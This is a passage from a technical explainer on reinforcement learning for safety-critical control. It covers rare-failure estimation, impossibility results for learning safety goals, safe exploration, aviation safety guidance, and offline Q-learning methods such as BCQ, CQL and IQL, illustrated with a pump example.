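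Importance sampling reduces the number of simulated trials needed by making failures artificially common and giving each one less weight. For example, if the simulator's failure probability is raised from 0.001 to 0.5, each failure counts as 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 of a failure. A thousand trials then estimate the original failure probability with a standard error of about 3% of that probability. Ordinary sampling would need about a million trials for the same precision.

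The weight of 0.002 already contains the probability that the trials are supposed to estimate, so in this example the method only returns a number that someone put in. Importance sampling is more useful when a failure requires a combination of events. If a crash requires three independent faults, each with a probability of 0.001, its probability is 10⁻⁹, and importance sampling can find such combinations quickly in a system too complicated for a direct calculation. But if a single cause produces all three faults one time in a million, the true probability is about a thousand times higher. Butler and Finelli make a related objection to backup programs written by separate teams. The calculated reliability depends on the programs failing independently, and no feasible experiment can confirm this independence at such low failure rates.

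Checking the simulator against reality has the same problem. Engineers would need three billion real hours to show by counting alone that the simulator leaves out no fatal event more common than 10⁻⁹ per hour. Physical knowledge, such as the measured strength of each part and a tested law of how cracks grow, can replace some of those hours, but this is knowledge about the transition function, which a Q-learner does not have.

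### Two plants that no finite record can tell apart

A fixed target such as 10⁻⁹ requires an enormous but finite number of trials. No fixed number is enough for the goal "never enter a failure state" with no time limit. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) and *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) proved this independently.

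The guarantee they rule out is "probably approximately correct", or PAC. An algorithm has this guarantee if we can calculate in advance how many samples are enough to find a nearly optimal policy, given the numbers of states and actions and the desired accuracy and confidence. Algorithms with this guarantee exist for discounted rewards.

Both proofs use a pair of nearly identical processes. For example, these could be two plants, each with a pump that has two settings, A and B. In plant 1, setting A never breaks the pump and setting B breaks it with probability p at each step. In plant 2, the two settings are swapped. The learner is not told which plant it is in.

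1. Suppose the designers of an algorithm state that a million samples are always enough to find a nearly optimal policy with 95% probability.
2. Let p be 10⁻⁷. In either plant, a million samples then contain no breakage with a probability of at least 90%.
3. Without a breakage, the two plants produce the same data, so the algorithm has no basis for choosing differently in one than in the other.
4. No choice is good in both. Always using A keeps the pump running forever in plant 1, but is certain to break it eventually in plant 2.

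In at least one of the plants, the algorithm therefore ends up with a bad policy at least 45% of the time. The designers could raise their figure to a billion, but a smaller p would defeat that too. In general, if the algorithm may fail with probability at most δ, the number of samples N has to satisfy

$$N \ge \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}$$

With δ = 0.05, this is 230 samples for p = 0.01 and 2.3 billion for p = 10⁻⁹. Because p can be arbitrarily small, no fixed number of samples is enough for every plant. The result holds even for a learner with a simulator.

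Yang and colleagues also tested several published algorithms, including a form of Q-learning, on a small process of this kind. They varied p from 0.1 down to 0.001 and the number of samples from 10 to 100,000. The smaller p was, the more samples each algorithm needed to find a nearly optimal policy 90% of the time. On a real system p is unknown, so nobody can use such an experiment to decide when to stop sampling.

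### Which goals escape

Discounted rewards avoid this problem because a tiny change in the transition function changes them only slightly. With γ = 0.9, always running the original pump fast is worth 20 if it cannot break and 19.9998 if it has a one-in-a-million chance of breaking at each step. A learner that confuses these two pumps loses almost no reward. But the probability that the pump never breaks is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. Alur and colleagues call goals like discounted reward robust, and they prove that no translation of safety goals into discounted rewards can be robust if each step of the translated problem uses at most one step of the real one.

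A time limit also restores the guarantee. Yang and colleagues consider goals written in linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "eventually". They prove that such a goal is learnable with a PAC guarantee if and only if, for some fixed number N, the first N steps of any run determine whether it meets the goal. "No breakage in the next 1,000 steps" satisfies this condition, unlike "no breakage ever".

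The time limit makes testing easier because the operator can ignore failures that are very unlikely to occur within it. If the operator accepts a 1% chance of breaking the pump in 1,000 steps, a setting that breaks it less than once in 100,000 steps is good enough, and about 300,000 steps without a failure will show that with 95% confidence. Longer runs require more testing. For a controller that has to run for a year with a 1% chance of failure, the same confidence requires about 300 years without a failure.

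Extra knowledge about the transition function can also help. If engineers know that every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.001, then 2,995 fast steps without a breakage show with 95% confidence that a fast step cannot break the pump. Alur and colleagues report that other algorithms assume the learner knows which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are. Both kinds of knowledge are hard to get from data. For example, a minimum probability of 0.001 means that no transition can have a probability of 1 in 10,000, and a short record could not support that claim.

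One can also give up guarantees for a fixed number of samples and ask only for convergence in the limit. Chang and Bansal (2026), in *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs*, prove this kind of convergence for goals of reaching a target. Their algorithm, Quasar, is Q-learning without a discount (γ = 1). It fixes the value at 1 in target states and 0 in all other end states, so the other entries come to estimate the probability of reaching the target. Because the usual contraction argument fails without a discount, they use one that weights errors by the expected time until the run ends.

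The theorem requires that the system cannot stay forever in any set of states without ending the run. A flight that always ends in a landing or a crash meets this condition, so avoiding a crash is the same as reaching a landing. A pump that can run slowly forever does not meet it, for the same reason that training an undiscounted safety critic could not determine a value for always running slowly. Chang and Bansal point out that each such set of states can first be merged into a single state, but finding these sets requires knowing which transitions are possible. Even where the theorem applies, it does not bound how long the policy will take to become good.

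### Learning which actions are fatal

The proofs above cover only the number of samples needed, but for a learner on a real machine, some of those samples are accidents. A learner that starts with no knowledge can discover that an action is fatal only by taking it. Measuring a small failure probability takes even more accidents, because the relative standard error is about 1/√k after k failures. Reducing that error to 20% takes about 25 broken pumps, however rarely pumps break.

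Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues (2019) state in *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* that, without further assumptions, a robot cannot safely take even its first action. They therefore assume that some states are known to be safe, that routes between those states are known, and that the transition function is deterministic and smooth. Smooth means that if the robot takes the same action in two states a distance d apart, the outcomes are at most L times d apart, where L is a known constant. A comparable condition covers similar actions in the same state. They count any state as safe if the robot can certainly return from it to the original safe set.

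For example, suppose a robot on a track knows that positions from 0 to 4 metres are safe, that backing up from 4 metres takes it to 3, and that L is 2. If it backs up from 4.5 metres, it must end within 2 × 0.5 = 1 metre of position 3, so between 2 and 4. That whole range is safe, so 4.5 metres is safe too, although the robot has never been there. Backing up from 5.5 metres could take it anywhere from 0 to 6, which includes positions not known to be safe, so the robot cannot yet go that far. It moves a little way out, records what happens, recalculates the safe set and repeats. Bıyık and colleagues choose each new action to remove as much uncertainty as possible per step travelled.

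If the assumptions hold, the robot never enters an unsafe state. Setting L too high only slows exploration, but setting it too low can be fatal. The risk is greatest at a cliff edge, where moving one centimetre can make the robot fall and an estimate of L from flat ground would be far too small. The method also does not cover the pump, because surviving one fast step does not show that the next will have the same outcome.

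### Safe-Support Q-Learning

*Safe-Support Q-Learning* (Lim, Jeong and Lee, 2026) avoids unsafe exploration by leaving all exploration to a behaviour policy that already stays within a safe set. This policy need not perform well, but its actions must vary enough for the learner to find improvements. It can be an existing controller with added randomness, or a network that imitates a record of safe operation.

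Ordinary Q-learning on such data has an obvious weakness. The record contains no accidents, so nothing in it lowers the value of a dangerous action. Lim and colleagues therefore replace the maximum in the Q-learning target with an average that favours the actions of the behaviour policy:

$$y = r + \gamma\,\lambda \ln \sum_{a'} \tilde\pi_b(a' \mid s')\, e^{Q(s',a')/\lambda}$$

Here π̃_b is the behaviour policy, mixed with a small amount of uniformly random choice so that no action has probability zero. This randomness is added only for the calculation, not while collecting data. After training, the new policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to π̃_b(a|s) e^(Q(s,a)/λ). The smaller λ is, the more the new policy follows the estimated values rather than the behaviour policy.

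Suppose the pump's operators always run it slow, λ is 1, and π̃_b gives fast a probability of 0.01. If the table entry for fast stays at its starting value of 0, the estimate for slow settles at 9.91 and the new policy picks fast about once in two million steps. The log has no fast steps, so a neural network's estimate for fast could be anything. Fast becomes as likely as slow once its estimate is 4.6 higher than the estimate for slow, because π̃_b makes slow 99 times as likely as fast and e^4.6 is about 99. The formula gives some protection against overestimated actions, and the amount depends on λ.

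Lim and colleagues tested their method on two small standard tasks. In FrozenLake, a player must cross a 16-square grid without falling into a hole. Both their method and ordinary Q-learning, trained on the same safe behaviour policy, ended up better than that policy. Their method learned faster and varied less between runs, while ordinary Q-learning overestimated the values of squares near the holes.

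Lim and colleagues compared their method with DQN and several methods designed for fixed data on Cart-Pole. With discrete actions, their method learned to balance the pole for the full episode, while most of the others failed or were unstable. Among policies with a perfect score, its policies also let the pole tilt least. In the two most restricted settings, it performed poorly and its value estimates were unreliable, which they attribute to an inaccurate estimate of the behaviour policy.

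The scheme's safety depends on the behaviour policy, as Lim and colleagues acknowledge. They assume that this policy stays in the safe set, but allow a small probability of unsafe visits in practice. They also note that a policy imitated from safe data can still leave the safe set when it runs. Both test tasks have well-known good controllers, which makes a suitable behaviour policy easier to find than it would be for a new chemical plant.

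The rule of three also applies to evidence for the assumption. An existing controller that has run for 10,000 steps without failing could still have a failure rate as high as three in 10,000. If someone has removed the accidents from a record, it cannot be used to set any upper limit on the failure rate. For example, if engineers delete the 100 breakages from a log of 10,000 fast steps, the remaining 9,900 steps contain no evidence that running fast can break the pump.

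### What regulators and safety engineers require

Trial runs cannot demonstrate a failure rate of 10⁻⁹, so aviation authorities do not rely on them alone. The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) *System Safety Assessments* (August 2024) revised the rules for aircraft systems. Under the accompanying guidance, *AC 25.1309-1B*, which covers aircraft systems in general, designers should assume that any single element can fail during any flight, however unlikely, and make sure that no such failure is catastrophic. They can do this through redundancy, separation between components and warnings to the crew, among other methods. Numerical failure probabilities only supplement engineering judgement.

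For complex software, the guidance also relies on "development assurance", meaning planned and systematic work to find and correct errors in the requirements, the design and the implementation. This is difficult to apply to a deep Q-network because no requirement corresponds to a particular weight, so an engineer cannot check a weight against a requirement as they would a line of code. The fail-safe principle is easier to apply. Designers can assume that the network may command the worst possible action at any moment, and give an independent component the authority to override it.

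European guidance specific to machine learning is further along, but the part on reinforcement learning is still a draft. In November 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) opened a three-month consultation on NPA 2025-07, its first regulatory proposal on AI. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the proposal gives guidance on trustworthiness in line with the EU's AI Act, and EASA planned a second proposal for 2026. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that NPA 2025-07 covers supervised and unsupervised learning and leaves reinforcement learning for a later extension.

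Issue 03 of EASA's Concept Paper on AI extends the agency's technical guidance to reinforcement learning, but EASA (2026) still described that issue as "proposed" in a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities. A developer who wants to put a learned controller in a European aircraft can therefore see the direction of the guidance but has no final rule to comply with.

Safety engineers in many industries present their evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a particular environment. Bragg and Habli (2018), in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, drew up an early outline for reinforcement learning at the missile manufacturer MBDA and the University of York. It has four claims to support:

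- The system is in a safe configuration now.
- When it learns something and changes its behaviour, the change introduces no new hazard.
- If it cannot change safely, it can move safely to a fail-safe state.
- That fail-safe state is itself safe.

The second claim is hardest to support for a controller that keeps learning in service, since every update produces a policy with no operating record. A controller whose weights are frozen before deployment avoids this problem, but it does not adapt when the equipment wears. Bragg and Habli do not specify what evidence would establish each claim. They also warn that too many restrictions on the learner can make a system less safe, for instance by ruling out the action that would have prevented an accident.

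One recommendation is to monitor for warning signs during operation instead of waiting for accidents. Warning signs are more common than failures, so it takes less data to estimate how often they occur. If pressure in a plant exceeds a warning level once a day, a month of operation gives a usable estimate of that frequency. To turn the estimate into a failure probability, engineers also need to know how often high pressure leads to a rupture. If no rupture has ever occurred, they have to get that number from a model of the plant.

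## What goes wrong when past data are the only source of learning

A hospital or a power plant may have years of records and good reasons not to let a program experiment. Offline (or batch) reinforcement learning learns a policy from such a fixed record, with no new interaction. Q-learning can be applied offline because its update accepts transitions from any behaviour policy. But the update keeps reusing the same transitions, so it finds the policy that is best according to the record, which may not be best for the real system.

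### The decision process that a record defines

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, make this precise. They prove that tabular Q-learning on a fixed record B converges to the optimal values of a different decision process. This process has the same states and actions as the real one, plus one extra end state, and its transition probabilities are the frequencies in the record:

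$$p_B(s' \mid s,a) = \frac{N(s,a,s')}{N(s,a)}$$

Here N(s,a) is the number of times the record contains action a in state s, and N(s,a,s') is the number of those times the next state was s'. If N(s,a) = 0, action a leads from s straight to the extra end state, with a reward equal to the table's starting value for (s,a).

If Q-learning samples from a fixed record forever, it visits every recorded state-action pair infinitely often and draws next states with the frequencies found in the record. The ordinary convergence theorem therefore applies to the decision process those frequencies define. The entry for an unrecorded pair never changes, so learning treats that pair like an action that ends the run with a fixed reward equal to the entry.

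Suppose a record holds 100 steps with the pump running fast and no breakage. Q-learning then gives running fast a value of 20 whatever the penalty for a breakage, as with the failure-free replay store described earlier. With a penalty of 500, the true value of running fast is 5.91, less than the 10 for running slow.

If the operators only ever ran the pump slow and the table starts with 15 for fast, the target for slow is 1 + 0.9 × 15 = 14.5. The estimate for slow settles there and the estimate for fast stays at 15, so the policy picks fast, which the operators never tried. Any starting value above 10 has this result. With a starting value of 5, the same log gives 10 for slow and the policy runs the pump slow, so the pump's speed depends on a placeholder that a programmer chose.

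### Extrapolation error and its three sources

Fujimoto and colleagues introduced the term "extrapolation error" for the error in a value estimate that comes from a mismatch between the record and the states and actions a policy would reach. For a table, they define it as the true value of a policy minus its value in the record's process, and it satisfies an equation much like Bellman's:

$$\epsilon(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \big(T(s' \mid s,a) - p_B(s' \mid s,a)\big)\big(r + \gamma V_B(s')\big) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,\epsilon(s',\pi(s'))$$

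V_B is the policy's value in the record's process, and π(s') is the action it takes in s'. The first sum is the error from one step, and the second adds the errors from later steps. For the pump with no penalty and 100 fast steps without breakage, one step contributes −0.18. Each later step contributes 0.9 × 0.99 times as much as the step before it, so the total is −0.18/(1 − 0.9 × 0.99) = −0.18/0.109 = −1.65, which is the true value of 18.35 minus the estimate of 20.

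The error is zero for every possible reward function only if the transition frequencies in the data equal the true probabilities in every state the policy reaches. One observation of each action is enough in a deterministic process, but a random process can require infinitely many.

With a neural network, the error has three sources:

- **Absent data.** If the record contains nothing close to a state and action, the network's estimate for them can be arbitrarily wrong. It takes the place of the starting value of 15 in the pump example.
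- **Biased transition frequencies.** A finite sample of a random process rarely has the true frequencies, as with the 100 fast steps.
- **Mismatched training weights.** Training reduces the average error over the record, so common situations count most. Suppose a network gives the same estimate to two similar states that are really worth 10 and 0. If 99% of the data come from the better one, the estimate will be 9.9. That is accurate enough for the operators' own policy, but badly wrong for a new policy that spends its time in the worse state.

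Changing the weights to match the new policy would help in the last case, but Fujimoto and colleagues point out that it can't help if the past data lack the states and actions that the new policy reaches.

These errors can go in either direction, but taking the maximum tends to select estimates that are too high, as it does with ordinary noise. Suppose the one recorded action is worth 10 and each untried action is worth 5, and the network's estimates for the untried actions have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 3. A single untried action then has a 5% chance of looking better than the recorded one, but with twenty untried actions, the chance that at least one looks better is 62%.

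An online learner also overestimates the value of some actions, but it tries those actions, receives less reward than expected and lowers its estimates. Fujimoto and colleagues note that overestimation can even be useful online, because it leads the learner to explore. An offline learner never tries the actions, so its estimates stay too high until someone deploys the policy. In a safety-critical system, the policy may then cause an accident before anyone discovers the error.

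The problem can occur even when the data record perfect behaviour and the method uses no neural network. In one example from Fujimoto and colleagues, the best policy takes action A in the first of two states, for a reward of 1, and action B in the second, which returns the system to the first. The data contain only these two transitions. Fujimoto and colleagues apply a kernel method, which estimates an action's value from recorded uses of the same action in similar states. With only one example of each action, and γ = 0.9, the method estimates A at 5.26 and B at 4.74 in both states, so the resulting policy always takes A.

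### Three experiments with a hopping robot

Fujimoto and colleagues tested offline learning on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forwards. Its actions are continuous, so an algorithm can't compare them all. The researchers therefore used DDPG, a relative of DQN that trains a second network to output the action with the highest estimated value. In each experiment, one DDPG agent controlled the robot and a second learned only from the resulting data.

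| Experiment | Data for the offline agent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Final buffer | Every transition from a million steps of training, with large random noise added to the actions | Performed much worse than the first agent, with highly unstable value estimates |
| Concurrent | The first agent's replay store, which both agents trained on at the same time | Performed worse in every trial, with diverging estimates |
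| Imitation | A million transitions from a fully trained agent | Soon chose actions the expert would not take, and failed to learn |

The concurrent experiment is the most surprising because both agents used the same algorithm and data. They started with different networks, and only one chose the actions. That agent's value estimates remained stable because its own mistakes kept appearing in the data. The imitation experiment resembles how an operator might hope to use a log of good practice. The log in that experiment contained almost nothing about bad actions, so it did not keep the value estimates for those actions low.

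### Atari with a narrow record and a broad one

Later in 2019, Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues repeated the test on nine Atari games, where the actions are discrete (*Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*). A partly trained DQN played each game to collect 10 million transitions, choosing 20% of its actions at random in most episodes and almost none in the rest. DQN and two more recent variants then trained on these transitions. Even the best of the three, QR-DQN, which estimates the distribution of returns instead of only their average, generally scored below the noisy policy that had produced the data.

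Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi (2019), in *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, reached the opposite conclusion from 60 Atari games. For each agent and game, they recorded 50 million transitions covering a DQN's training from its first random moves to its final policy. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the fully trained DQN scores 100, the original DQN algorithm had a median score of 83 when trained offline. With a newer optimiser it reached 112, and QR-DQN reached 119. The best method, which trains on random mixtures of many value estimates, scored 124 and beat the fully trained DQN on 49 of the 60 games.

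The two sets of results are compatible because they came from very different data. Agarwal and colleagues attribute their success to the size and diversity of their data and to the choice of algorithm. In a test on five games, training on a random tenth of the data roughly matched the online DQN on most of them, but performance fell drastically with a hundredth. Their data also included the many mistakes a DQN makes while it learns, which a chemical plant can't collect without risk as a game company can.

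Agarwal and colleagues also used the game to decide when to stop training. The offline agents got worse if trained too long, so the researchers tested them in the game at intervals. They acknowledge that truly offline learning would have to make this decision from the recorded data alone.

### Batch-constrained Q-learning

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup's own remedy is to leave unrecorded actions out of the maximum. For a table, the target becomes

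$$r + \gamma \max_{a' :\, (s',a') \in B} Q(s',a')$$

and the policy also chooses only among recorded actions. On the pump log with only slow steps, the starting value for fast no longer matters. The estimate for slow settles at 10, and the pump runs slow.

In a deterministic process, one method provably finds the best policy that uses only recorded transitions, provided that every recorded next state, unless it ends the run, is also the starting state of a recorded transition. From any recorded state, this policy does at least as well as the one that produced the data.

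The pump is not deterministic, so the guarantee does not apply to it. If the data contain even one fast step that the pump happened to survive, the maximum includes the fast action, with a value of 20.

The version for neural networks, batch-constrained deep Q-learning or BCQ, has to judge which actions count as recorded, because almost every camera image is new. For discrete actions, the Atari study by Fujimoto and colleagues trains a network G to predict how often the behaviour policy takes each action, and allows only actions that satisfy

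$$\frac{G(a \mid s)}{\max_{\hat a} G(\hat a \mid s)} > \tau$$

With τ = 0, the method is ordinary Q-learning, and as τ approaches 1, it increasingly imitates the most common action. The experiments used τ = 0.3. For continuous actions, a generative network proposes several actions that resemble the data, another network adjusts them slightly, and the policy takes the one with the highest estimated value.

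BCQ matched or beat the behaviour policy in all the robot experiments. In one, the data came from an expert that chose 30% of its actions at random and added noise to the others, and BCQ did much better than this noisy expert. When Fujimoto, Meger and Precup allowed larger adjustments to the proposed actions, performance fell and the value estimates became less stable. On Atari, BCQ was the best offline method in all nine games, but in most of them it only matched the behaviour policy without its random moves. The Atari study describes this as closer to "robust imitation" than to true offline learning.

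Researchers also tried to detect unfamiliar actions by training four or ten value networks and choosing the action on which the networks disagreed least. This stabilised the value estimates, but the policy still strayed from the expert's actions.

### Conservative Q-learning

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, keep all actions available but lower the estimates of those that are rare in the data. Their method, CQL, adds a penalty to the usual squared error. A common version minimises

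$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim B}\Big[\ln \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} - \sum_a \pi_b(a \mid s)\,Q(s,a)\Big] + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s') \sim B}\big[(Q(s,a) - y)^2\big]$$

where π_b gives the action frequencies in the record, y is the usual target and α sets the strength of the penalty. The logarithm is close to the largest estimate in the state, so the first term lowers high estimates. The second raises the estimates of actions that are common in the record.

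For a table, setting the derivative to zero shows the effect on each recorded action:

$$Q(s,a) = y - \alpha\left(\frac{\sigma(a \mid s)}{\pi_b(a \mid s)} - 1\right), \qquad \sigma(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)}}$$

Here y is the average target for that action. CQL lowers an action's estimate if its share σ, calculated from the current estimates, is greater than its share of the data, and raises the estimate if σ is smaller. If an action is missing from the data, nothing balances the penalty, and its estimate keeps falling. On the slow-only pump log, the estimate for fast soon drops below the estimate for slow, which then approaches 10.

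Kumar and colleagues prove that a simpler version, with only the lowering term, gives estimates no higher than the true values if α is large enough. Adding the raising term tightens the bound, but the bound then applies only to the policy's average value, so single actions can be overestimated. The required α shrinks as data accumulate, but it also depends on how random the rewards and transitions are, which for the pump includes the unknown probability of breakage.

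"Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning" reports that its method, CQL, often achieved two to five times the final return of earlier offline methods. Unlike the other methods tested, CQL also outperformed simple imitation on several realistic datasets collected from people.

### Implicit Q-learning

Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, avoid asking the network about unrecorded actions at all. Their method, IQL, trains a second function V(s) to approximate the value of the best recorded action in each state. It minimises

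$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim B}\big[\,|\tau - \mathbf{1}(u<0)|\;u^2\,\big], \qquad u = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

The bold 1 equals one if u is negative and zero otherwise. The squared error therefore has weight τ when the action is better than V(s) and 1 − τ when it is worse. The resulting V(s) is called an expectile. If a record contains two actions equally often, with values of 10 and 0, then V is 5 for τ = 0.5, 9 for τ = 0.9 and 9.9 for τ = 0.99. Kostrikov and colleagues prove that V approaches the value of the best recorded action as τ approaches 1.

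IQL then trains Q(s,a) towards r + γV(s') with an ordinary squared error. This separation matters for safety because if IQL applied the uneven weights directly to the targets, it would also favour lucky outcomes. With τ = 0.9, each step that the pump survived would count nine times as much as one that broke it, and fast would appear to break the pump once in about 890 steps instead of once in 100.

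The last stage trains the policy to imitate the recorded actions, weighting each by e^(β(Q−V)). As β increases, the policy shifts from nearly plain imitation to concentrating on the actions with the highest estimated values.

The main advantage of implicit Q-learning (IQL) is that it can combine parts of different runs. In the Ant Maze tasks, a simulated four-legged robot has to cross a maze, and most of the datasets contain few or no good complete routes. IQL scored a total of 378 on six of these tasks, compared with 304 for conservative Q-learning (CQL) and 100 for plain imitation. On nine simpler movement tasks, IQL and CQL were about equal, at 692 and 699. In a separate set of runs, IQL's total on the maze tasks rose from 370 to 474 after a million steps of further learning in the mazes themselves.

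### What recent comparisons found

Recent comparisons have not shown any one method to be clearly best. *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning (2026)* used several offline methods with default settings. IQL was the most robust across tasks. CQL generally did about as well, and significantly better in two environments, but needed more computation. TD3+BC, which adds an imitation term to a successor of DDPG, generally scored lower, possibly because it was not tuned for each task.

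*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse SLAM Throughput Control* (2026) compares three methods on a warehouse control problem, with five training runs per method. The figures are average changes relative to the baseline.

| Method | Estimated long-term value | Immediate reward | Range of immediate reward across runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | +23% | −114% | −226% to +17% |
| BCQ | +10% | +1% | −2% to +4% |
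| TD3+BC | +10% | −3% | −12% to +1% |

CQL had by far the best estimated value but also by far the worst immediate reward. A good policy can give up immediate reward for later gains, but runs that differed only in their random seed ranged from a gain of 17% to a loss of 226%. An operator who chose by estimated value would pick CQL, so the reliability of such estimates matters a great deal.

How closely a policy is tied to the data matters as much as the choice of method. Choi, Cho and Hong (2026), in *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?*, varied this for TD3+BC on nine simulated movement tasks. The average score was 66.6 when the policy stayed close to the recorded actions, 41.9 with a looser tie and 19.3 with the loosest. Training a chain of four policies, each tied to the one before it instead of to the data, raised these averages to 69.1, 79.9 and 41.4. With value estimates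 from IQL, longer chains helped on some tasks but failed completely on others where a single step worked well. So choosing the right setting seems to require trying out the policies, which offline learning is supposed to avoid.

More data may not solve the problem. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) tested offline methods on difficult tasks with up to 1,000 times as much data as usual, and many of the methods stopped improving well below the maximum score. The paper attributes this mainly to long horizons, and methods that shortened the horizon did much better.

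*Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows, however, that shortening the horizon by learning from fixed-length segments can make a good and a bad policy indistinguishable, even in simple deterministic processes with unlimited data. For example, if a fast step cracks a pump that breaks 50 steps later, no ten-step segment contains both the fast step and the breakage.

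### Staying close to the data can be unsafe

BCQ, CQL and IQL steer policies away from actions that are rare in the data, but these are not always the dangerous ones. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Ni, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes conservatism as the field's dominant design principle, meant to keep policies safe and robust. Whether it does so depends on which actions the operators took when the data were recorded.

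Suppose each breakage has a penalty of 500, so slow is the right choice. The table below gives the speed each method chooses for three logs, calculated for a table of values with γ = 0.9. Where a speed has no percentage, the method chooses it on more than 99% of steps.

| Method | Only slow steps; fast starts at 15 | Very long log, 95% fast, breakages at the true rate | 95 fast and 5 slow steps, no breakage |
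|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Q-learning | Fast | Slow | Fast |
| BCQ, τ = 0.3 | Slow | Fast | Fast |
| CQL, α = 1 | Slow | Fast | Fast |
| IQL, τ = 0.7, β = 3 | Slow | Slow | Fast |
| IQL, τ = 0.7, β = 0.5 | Slow | Fast on 74% of steps | Fast on 97% of steps |

With the slow-only log, all the cautious methods prevent the mistake that plain Q-learning makes. The very long log contains enough evidence for plain Q-learning to choose slow. But BCQ excludes slow because the operators chose it only about a nineteenth as often as fast. CQL lowers its estimate for slow for the same reason and ends with about −25.3 for fast and −26.3 for slow, although always running slow is worth 10. It would choose slow only with α below about 0.4. IQL gets the answer right with β = 3 but mostly runs fast with β = 0.5. Kostrikov and colleagues used both settings, for different groups of tasks.

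With the short log, every method runs the pump fast, because the log contains no evidence that this is dangerous and the operators tended to do the same. Such a log is not unusual, since 95 fast steps pass without a breakage 38% of the time.

The same problem affects emergency actions. Suppose that when the plant was in a particular dangerous state, operators shut it down one time in ten and otherwise kept it running. BCQ with τ = 0.3 then removes shutdown from the options in that state, however high its estimated value. Staying close to the data is safe only if the operators' usual behaviour was safe, an assumption that Safe-Support Q-Learning states explicitly.

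Even if the recorded operators were safe, a policy that chooses familiar actions can still reach unfamiliar states. If it departs from the operators' behaviour on 1% of steps, it has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 steps, and each departure can lead to a state that is not in the record. Kumar and colleagues note that training never computes values for such states, so the problem appears only when the policy runs. Ni and colleagues add that conservative training rarely prepares a policy for these states, which can make the policy brittle when it is most uncertain.

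Ni and colleagues propose that offline learning should produce policies that can explore and correct themselves after deployment, at least where further learning is possible. They argue that such policies can still avoid risk. But the feedback would have to come from the running system, so if the past data don't show that an action is dangerous, the policy may get that feedback only when the action first breaks something.

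## How much the past data would have to cover

Offline methods such as BCQ and CQL keep a policy close to the recorded actions, but the policy can still be bad, as in the pump logs example. To guarantee a nearly optimal policy, we need assumptions about what the recorded data contain and which value functions the learner can represent. Researchers have studied which assumptions are enough since the early 2000s, and some of the main answers date from 2026.

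### Coverage, realizability and completeness

The standard measure of coverage is the concentrability coefficient, which Rémi Munos introduced in 2003. Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, use a simple version:

$$C = \max_{\pi,\,h,\,s,\,a} \frac{P_\pi(s_h = s,\; a_h = a)}{\mu(s,a)}$$

The numerator is the probability that policy π is in state s and takes action a at step h. The denominator μ(s,a) is that pair's share of the data. The maximum is over all policies, steps and pairs, so C is large if even one policy often reaches a pair that is rare in the data.

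Suppose a pump log has 98% slow steps, 1% fast steps and 1% steps with a broken pump. A policy that starts with a fast step takes it with probability 1, so the ratio for fast steps is 1/0.01 = 100. If the policy keeps running the pump fast, the pump will almost certainly break eventually, so the ratio for broken steps also approaches 100. The ratio for slow steps is only 1/0.98 ≈ 1.02. C is the largest of these ratios, so it is 100. The best possible log contains a third of each kind of step and has C = 3. If the operators never ran the pump fast, C is infinite.

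For some systems, C is large for every possible log. If a system makes 20 yes-or-no decisions and each sequence of decisions leads to a different final state, there are just over a million final states, and for each one there is a policy that always reaches it. At least one of these states makes up less than a millionth of the data, so C is over a million. Chen and Jiang prove that without restrictions on the transition function, a learner can need an exponential number of samples even with the most favourable data.

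The other assumptions concern the function class, the set of value functions the learner can represent. Realizability means that the class contains Q*. Completeness means that the class contains the exact Bellman backup of every function in it.

The earlier two-state example, with estimates w and 2w, is realizable because w = 0 gives the correct values. It is not complete, because backing up the estimates 1 and 2 gives values that no w can represent.

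Making the class larger never harms realizability, but it can destroy completeness, so a larger neural network can lose a guarantee that a smaller one had. On the pump, a class that contains only Q* is complete because a backup leaves Q* unchanged. If we add the table of zeros, the class must also contain its backup (2 for fast and 1 for slow), the backup of that table (3.78 and 2.80), and so on forever, so no finite class that contains the table of zeros is complete.

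### A guarantee that does not depend on the number of states

With full coverage and completeness, a simple method works. Fitted Q-iteration computes a target for every recorded transition from its current value function, fits a new function to all the targets by least squares, and repeats. Chen and Jiang describe DQN with a slowly updated target network, when it runs on off-policy data, as an approximation of this method. They prove that, for a complete class F, the final policy is within ε of optimal with probability 1 − δ after enough iterations if the number of samples is of the order of

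$$n = \frac{C\,\ln(|F|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2 (1-\gamma)^4}$$

where ε is a fraction of the largest possible value. The number of states does not appear, so the guarantee also applies to camera images. The size of the class appears only inside a logarithm. For C = 100, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and a class of a million functions, the formula gives 1.7 billion transitions, and doubling the class adds about 4%. Doubling C doubles the requirement.

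### Why coverage and realizability are not enough

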